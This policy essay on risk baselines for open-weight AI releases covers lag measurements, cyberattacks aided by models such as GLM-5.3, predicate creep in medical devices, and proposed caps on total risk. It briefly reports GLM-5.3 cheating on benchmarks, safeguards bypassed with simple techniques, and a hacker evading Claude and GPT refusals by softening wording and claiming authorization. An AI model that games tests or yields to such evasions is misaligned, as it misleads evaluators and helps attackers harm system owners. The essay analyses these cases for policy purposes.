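Epoch AI measures the lag with an index of general ability, used in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), and a separate index for cybersecurity, used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The US and British governments also run their own tests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers both kinds of ability. Britain's AISI followed its July results with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

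| Measurement in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| CAISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
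| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The variation comes partly from which ability each group tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but about five months behind on AISI's simulated cyberattacks. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, with a shorter lag in cybersecurity. A sudden advance by a closed model can also explain some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cybersecurity, so open models that kept to their old pace would have looked further behind. CAISI and AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before that advance.

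The measured lag also depends on the type of test. AISI gave GLM-5.2 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and found it about four months behind. It also had the model attack simulated networks, including one that requires 32 successive steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

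Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that questions and answers on the internet end up in training data. Models can also get answers by breaking the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this in outside tests. AISI, by contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

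Finally, researchers have to decide which closed models count. Raschka counts only those available to the public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This choice is reasonable for estimating what an ordinary criminal could already use, but less useful for estimating how much warning defenders had, since a few of them may have used a restricted model months before the public could.

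A developer deciding on a particular release therefore can't apply a general lag of three months to hacking or biology. It has to test the best open model on the harm in question.

### A release in month 7

The lag between closed and open-weight models determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind safeguards. In an invented example, criminals do 10 units of damage a month before any model has the ability. In month 0, a company offers closed model A, which has the ability, with safeguards that hold fairly well. A second company releases an open-weight model with the same ability in month 6, and a third company releases a similar one in month 7.

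| Month | Release | Damage per month afterwards | Increase over the month before | Increase since before month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed model A | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Open-weight model B | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| 7 | Open-weight model C | 30.5 | 0.5 | 20.5 |

C's developer can truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk. The same kind of release added 36 times as much in month 6, yet the world is no safer in month 7. The marginal risk fell because the damage had already risen, so someone who read only the fourth column might wrongly think that open-weight releases had become safe.

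The lag also affects B's developer, who might expect C to come out in month 7 in any case. Publishing B would then bring the damage forward by one month, adding 18 units, and would add 0.5 units a month after that. If the next open model were six months away, bringing the damage forward would add 108 units. Estimates of the lag could help a developer make this calculation, but the result would still depend on a forecast. Several developers could each publish because they expected the others to, and so bring about the releases they had used as an excuse.

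### When a developer's own release becomes the baseline

If the same company publishes both B and C, B still belongs in a moving baseline by month 7, because anyone can download it by then. The company can therefore report that C adds 0.5 units a month, although its two releases have together added 18.5. The lower figure is the right one for deciding whether to publish C, since withholding C would not undo the release of B, but it understates how much risk the company has added in total. The company can avoid this confusion by also reporting the risk against a baseline that excludes its own models.

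Z.ai's releases in 2026 show how quickly this can happen. The Chinese company published GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai says on its page for the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, that the two share the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the additional training after a model's initial training on text. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for exploiting vulnerabilities.

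The shared base also means that GLM-5.2's scores understated the baseline it created. Another well-funded team could have downloaded the weights and tried to train similar skills into them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, to try to measure how capable such training could make it.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same dangerous ability, so it deliberately delayed the spread by giving access only to trusted defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical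 software.

The head start lasted less than five months. On August 14, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

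Reports of attacks followed in the autumn. On November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

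Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals had built these frameworks for authorized test attacks. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a hosted model.

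The two statements are compatible because, as the NCSC noted, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. It also noted that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The marginal risk from the tools therefore seems to have come more from an increase in the number of attempts than from an increase in what each attacker could do.

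### What the attacks reveal about open weights

The NCSC documented a rise in AI-assisted attacks and named open models as one of the means. The claim that open weights caused the rise is an inference. The timing fits, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 shortly before September, but the frameworks were also widely available, and the NCSC mentioned resold access to hosted models as an alternative. Without open models, some attackers would have paid a reseller instead. To estimate how many, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what else they could have obtained.

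Researchers at OALABS obtained the files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies earlier in the year with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and often gave only vague instructions, leaving the models to research targets and write the exploits. The two closed models flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The hacker got past those by wording the requests less aggressively and insisting that the work was authorized.

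Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the same hacker could now easily do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it. Researchers could test the claim by giving Qwen the same instructions against copies of the same systems. The case does show that the baseline was already high because closed models with weak safeguards were available. An open model of similar ability would have added little for this hacker, except a lower price and no risk of losing the account.

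Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had gone further that autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of great harm. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but not a sudden change.

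After the October vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain their software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a new period of instability. He still thought others had exaggerated when they called a leak of Mythos Preview a potential disaster.

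His comparison has a weakness even if GLM-5.3 did little damage. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to fix flaws for more than four months. If that work prevented harm, a calm September would show that the delay worked, but little about what the same weights would have done in April. The NCSC's account of a marked rise, which came after Lambert's essay, is consistent with his prediction of an acceleration, but it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from open models.

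### When waiting helps

A delay can lower the marginal risk of a release for two different reasons. Suppose publishing a model today would raise monthly damage from 12 units to 30, but publishing it a year later would add only 5. Defenses may have improved, so that the release would raise damage from 12 to 17. Or other open models may have already raised damage to 25, and the release would raise it to 30. The marginal risk is 5 in both cases, but people became safer only in the first. A developer can show which change happened by reporting the expected damage with and without the release.

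Thinking Machines Lab cleared its Inkling model for release by comparing it with existing open models. It also accepts the case for waiting, arguing that a model held back today can become less risky as defenses change, and that new evidence might then justify publishing the weights. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare.

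The benefit of delaying a release depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If a flaw affects 100,000 servers and their owners fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable ones each month, about 26,000 are still vulnerable after six months. Publishing a model that exploits the flaw at that point exposes about a quarter as many servers as it would have at the start. If nobody fixes anything, the delay only postpones the attacks. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after two months, when 64,000 servers are still vulnerable, waiting four more months achieves little.

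At the same rate, the number of vulnerable servers would fall by about 11% during a two-week delay like Z.ai's. Z.ai mainly used the time for its own evaluation and safeguards, and critics told Baptista and Chen that these would be harder to enforce after the release.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the fix shows them where the flaw was. In open-source software such as the Firefox browser, developers often publish the fix before users get the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it. Even so, a head start for the people who find flaws protects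 users only if updates reach them before attackers can study the fixes.

Restricted access also spreads the benefits of a delay unevenly. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to the partners of a few companies. A small team outside Project Glasswing could benefit when others fixed flaws in widely used software, but it could not search its own code with Mythos Preview. Staged release can reduce this problem, but each new group increases the chance that someone will misuse or resell their access.

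Delaying a release is most useful when defenders can act on the danger, their fixes reach users quickly, and no substitute is about to appear. Cybersecurity meets the first condition better than many fields, because one update can protect millions of computers. No comparable update protects people's photographs from software that makes sexual deepfakes. In such cases a delay still spares people harm while it lasts, but may do little to make the eventual release safer.

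Stronger models bring new problems even when defenders use the time well. On December 1, the NCSC urged organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network. The network had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Kimi K3.1 Pro had not managed to solve the network. If open models remain four to seven months behind, one will solve it between April and July 2027, although AISI cautions that past lags don't predict how quickly they will match the latest advances.

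## Whether small increases add up across releases

The main worry about moving baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* is that releases that each add little risk could add up to a large total. How large the total can get depends on the rule for approving releases and on whether anything reduces the risk between them.

### Two rules for approving a release

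Let R₀ be the risk before capable models existed and Rₖ the risk after release number k. An assessor with a moving baseline approves a release if it adds no more than a small amount, e, to the risk just before it. An assessor with a fixed baseline approves a release only if the total increase since the beginning stays within a limit, T:

moving baseline: Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁ ≤ e

fixed baseline: Rₖ − R₀ ≤ T

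Under the moving rule, n releases can raise the risk to R₀ + n × e, and the rule does not limit n. Suppose the risk is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, e is 0.1 percentage points, T is 1 percentage point, and every release adds the full 0.1 points.

| Release | Added by this release | Added since the beginning, if all go ahead | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
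| 1st | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | Approve | Approve |
| 10th | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | Approve | Approve |
| 11th | 0.1 points | 1.1 points | Approve | Refuse |
| 20th | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | Approve | Refuse |

With the moving baseline, the assessor approves all 20 releases, which together raise the risk by 2 points. With the fixed baseline, the assessor refuses the eleventh model, even though it adds no more risk than the first, so the total increase stops at 1 point.

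Small increases are also much harder to detect than their total. Suppose each release raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful task by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 6%. By the standard formula used in the first section, a trial would need about 890,000 people in each group to distinguish 6.1% from 6%. After 20 releases the chance would be 8%, which a trial could distinguish from 6% with about 2,550 people in each group. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor could find no significant difference 20 times in a row.

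### Smaller steps and more developers

Krueger's point about step size follows from the moving rule. A model that raises risk by 1 point fails a limit of 0.1 points, but ten successive versions that each raise it by 0.1 points all pass, and the risk ends up the same. A company that switches from yearly to monthly updates for ordinary commercial reasons will make each update look safer, even if it doesn't intend to.

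An assessor can make splitting an increase across releases less useful by comparing each new model with the last one examined thoroughly, rather than the last one released. Anthropic partly does this in its policy by promising a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already examined. Small increases then add up until they trigger a new analysis. But the newly analyzed model becomes the next baseline, so the total can still grow from one analysis to the next.

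Krueger also observed that a limit for each developer allows more total risk as the number of developers grows. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. In the example above, five developers that each release four models would reach 20 releases, and 2 points of added risk, in a year. Krueger acknowledges that simple addition overstates the total when the models' dangers overlap. Even so, a company that knows only its own releases can't tell how fast the total is rising.

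### Gradual and sudden erosion

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways that comparisons with competitors could weaken safety standards. In the "boiling frog" scenario, many companies each make a small, apparently justified reduction in their safeguards, and nobody notices the total. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons the usual precautions and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

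Suppose five companies' safeguards each stop 95% of attempts at misuse. In a gradual decline, every company weakens its safeguards by 2 percentage points every six months, each time pointing out that the others are no stricter. After three years the safeguards stop 83% of attempts, and the share that gets through has more than tripled, from 5% to 17%. In a sudden decline, one company weakens its safeguards until they stop only 40% of attempts, and the other four drop theirs to 45% within weeks.

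A limit on how much risk each release can add does little if the first company suddenly abandons its precautions. Its release would exceed the limit, but a company willing to do that will probably ignore the limit too. The other four companies can then argue that their own releases add little risk, because malicious users already have the first company's model.

A company can start a series of small increases in risk without being reckless. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta's 2025 framework weighed the benefits of a release as well as its risks, which might have led Meta to accept weaker safeguards on models below its critical threshold. Other companies that compared themselves with Meta could then have weakened their own safeguards.

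People are more likely to notice a sudden collapse than gradual erosion, and a public backlash might give governments a reason to intervene. Gradual erosion may not cause a backlash until a serious incident draws attention to the trend. Someone therefore has to record the total increase in risk across releases to detect gradual erosion, and someone needs the power to act within weeks to stop a sudden collapse.

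### When the increases do not add up

The moving rule allows a total increase of at most n × e, and the real increase may be much smaller. Total risk levels off while new models only repeat abilities that criminals can already use, but it rises again when a model can do something new.

Better defenses can also hold the total down, though how far depends heavily on how fast they improve. Suppose each release adds 0.1 points and, before the next one, defenders remove a tenth of the risk added so far. After 20 releases the increase is about 0.88 points instead of 2, and it never exceeds 1 point. The increase levels off at the amount each release adds divided by the share that defenders remove between releases. If they remove only 2%, the limit is 5 points.

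Withdrawing old models has a similar effect. If a company hosts its models and keeps only the latest five available, those five can never add more than 0.5 points in total. Open-weight models stay in circulation, so their contribution falls only if defenses improve or people stop using them.

The objection is therefore strongest when open-weight models keep gaining abilities that defenders are slow to counter, and weakest when companies replace one hosted model with another of about the same ability.

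### Medical devices approved by comparison

The United States has long judged medical devices against their predecessors. Most reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is at least as safe and effective as a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer rarely needs to run a clinical trial, and the predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k).

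After several rounds of clearance, a new device can be very different from the original, which researchers call predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that screens for illegal drugs. That kit was the predicate for software, cleared in 2005, that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and the software was the predicate for a 2008 test that helps identify where a cancer began. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but for very different medical purposes.

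In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) followed the chains of predicates behind 77 surgical meshes (implants for repairing soft tissue) that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The immediate predicates were on average only about four and a half years older than the meshes, but the chains went back an average of seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with published predicates, Zargar and Carr could trace 52 to products sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe and effective.

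Twelve of the 74 descended from at least one of three meshes that were recalled for design or material flaws. Each had been on the market for three to five years before its recall, long enough for other manufacturers to cite it. The recalls did not remove the later devices whose clearance depended on the flawed meshes.

Manufacturers can also combine features from several predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features from different earlier devices. Each feature had a record of safe use, so the implant went on sale without a clinical trial. The manufacturer later had to recall it because it shed particles. The paper also identifies 50 devices in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot, including some that the FDA classes with operating tables and surgical sponges.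 A series of language models could raise the same problem if each added an ability that looked harmless alone but became dangerous in combination with the others.

The strongest evidence that long chains harm patients comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), which examined the FDA's most serious recalls, those indicating a high probability of injury or death. Devices whose predicates had undergone such a recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to undergo one themselves (plausible range 3.6 to 11.4). This is a correlation, and some types of device may be more dangerous than others. It is also stronger evidence of harm from flawed predicates than from slow accumulation of risk, since a single bad comparison could produce the same result.

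Stricter review doesn't solve the whole problem. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade had serious recalls. No consistent set of characteristics identified these devices in advance, which is a reason to monitor products after release. Lefkovich and Rothenberg write that laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small changes to a device.

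In principle, 510(k) is stricter than a moving baseline for language models. A manufacturer has to show that its device is at least as safe as the predicate, so the permitted increase, e, is zero. Unsafe devices were still cleared because the comparisons were imperfect and some predicates were already unsafe. A rule that permits a small increase with each release would have the same weaknesses in addition to the permitted increase.

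### The French rule for trains and trams

The European transport principle that Williams and colleagues give as an example of marginal risk in other industries is called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good". French law contains a version for metros, trams and similar systems. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the government agency that oversees their safety, explains how builders should apply it. A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The comparison must take into account advances in good practice and lessons from experience, so the required standard rises as engineers learn to build safer trams.

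When a city replaces an old tram line with one that is at least as safe, the total risk stays level or falls. But the French rule also covers new systems. If one line has a serious accident every ten years on average, opening a second, equally safe line doubles the expected number of accidents. Releasing a language model is usually like opening a new line, because the older models remain available. With trams, the extra accidents come with extra journeys, so each passenger is as safe as before. But if the accident is a catastrophe that affects everyone, each added system increases the risk to every person, including those who never use it.

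Three other features of the French rule would limit common arguments for releasing a model:

- A builder can't claim credit for passengers who give up more dangerous road vehicles to take the new tram, because that would drag down the safety of future systems. By the same reasoning, a model's developer could not justify weak safeguards by saying that its users would otherwise choose a worse model.
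- A builder can't make up for a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, by reducing individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. A developer likewise could not offset a higher risk of catastrophe by preventing small frauds.
- A builder may compare a new system only with one that has a good record and that government inspectors accept as a reference. If an innovation has no suitable reference, the builder has to analyze its risks directly or show that it follows relevant standards.

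STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the principle of "at least equivalent overall" to automated road transport. A comparative rule can therefore be used for a fairly new technology, provided that somebody other than the builder approves the reference, whereas companies that build language models choose their own.

### A cap on the total

The simplest remedy is a fixed cap on the total risk that all releases together may add. A developer can't avoid the cap by splitting a release into smaller steps, and the limit stays the same however many developers there are. The allowance is difficult to share out, however. If regulators approve models in order of arrival, every company has a reason to hurry before its rivals use up the allowance. Regulators could instead divide it in advance, but a newcomer would then have to wait for a share or get one from an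 existing company.

A cap would also give companies a reason to prefer releases they can reverse. A company could get back the part of the allowance used by a hosted model if it withdrew the model, but published weights would use up their part for as long as the danger lasted.

The cap needs a rule for when total risk has already passed it. A strict reading of the formula would then forbid every release, even of a model that added no risk or helped defenders. An exception for models that add no risk would be sensible, but small increases are so hard to detect that companies could use the exception to return to the moving baseline. Regulators could require strong evidence that a model adds no risk, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it does.

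*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. If each model adds 0.1 points and the estimated total could be too low by 0.3 points, a regulator with a 1-point cap would stop approving releases at 0.7 points, after seven models instead of ten. The paper also recommends testing how models interact, which adding up their separate increases would miss. The researchers expect some of the most likely harms to come from AI systems' cumulative effect on important areas of life, such as widespread job losses or discrimination. A cap that covered only weapons and cyberattacks would leave these harms out.

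### A limit on the rate of increase

Krueger also mentioned limiting how fast a developer may increase the marginal risk, but had not seen anybody propose it. Such a limit would have to apply per month or year, not per release, or companies could get around it by releasing more often. It would also have to cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each stayed within their own limit could together exceed a safe rate.

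A rate limit only slows the accumulation unless something else reduces the risk. At 0.5 points a year, the total grows by 5 points in a decade. If defenders remove a quarter of the accumulated increase each year, the increase levels off at 2 points. The limit then works like a cap, and regulators could tighten it whenever defenses fell behind.

Nobody can measure the yearly change in total risk directly, but some measures of ability are available. One is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a company kept to its old release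 schedule at the new rate, each release would therefore reduce the loss by about seven times as much as before, while a yearly limit would allow the same total change per year as it did before the acceleration.

### Independent monitoring of the total

Caps and rate limits both require someone to add up the risk from all developers. Williams and colleagues consider gradual erosion especially plausible when no regulator or other body does this. Companies would have little reason to publicize a rising total even if they knew enough about their rivals' models to calculate it.

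The history of surgical meshes suggests that a practical first step would be to require every developer to name the models it used as its baseline. The FDA lists only a device's immediate predicates, so Zargar and Carr had to reconstruct the rest of each chain from individual summaries, many of them missing. If developers named their baselines, an outside body could trace the comparisons back to the beginning and repeat important tests against a fixed baseline.

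Monitoring can also detect harm that tests before release miss, but it works slowly. The FDA began warning about surgical meshes in 2008, after reports of injuries increased, and ordered stricter review for some of them in 2014. The agency could change the requirements for products already on the market, but no regulator can do that effectively for weights that people have downloaded. A monitoring body would therefore need authority to act on early signs of danger before the next release.

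### Proposals from late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared measure for such limits. They would agree on a first limit, with more to follow, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

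Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

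A limit set at a fixed capability score would stop developers from passing it through a series of small increases. A company would reach the same limit whether it took one release or ten, and a rival's release would not change it. But the limit would apply to the capability of each model, not to the combined risk from all of them, so twenty developers could each publish a model just below it. And if the companies themselves decided when to raise the limit, each increase could look small compared with the previous limit.

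Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a limit based only on perplexity would have treated them as equal, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking.

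On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that the measure is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which it does not cover. Companies also divide text into units differently, which affects the score. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred to cap computing power or delay deployment, because developers would keep discovering better methods while a limit on models was in force, and the risk could jump once the limit ended.

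Legislation could provide the enforcement that OpenAI's proposal lacks. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could compare several developers' models before release. This comes close to combining a rate limit with independent monitoring. However, growth in capability is only a rough guide to growth in risk, and American evaluators would not have access to foreign developers. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and at the hypothetical pace of 20 releases a year, developers would release another 30 models in that time.
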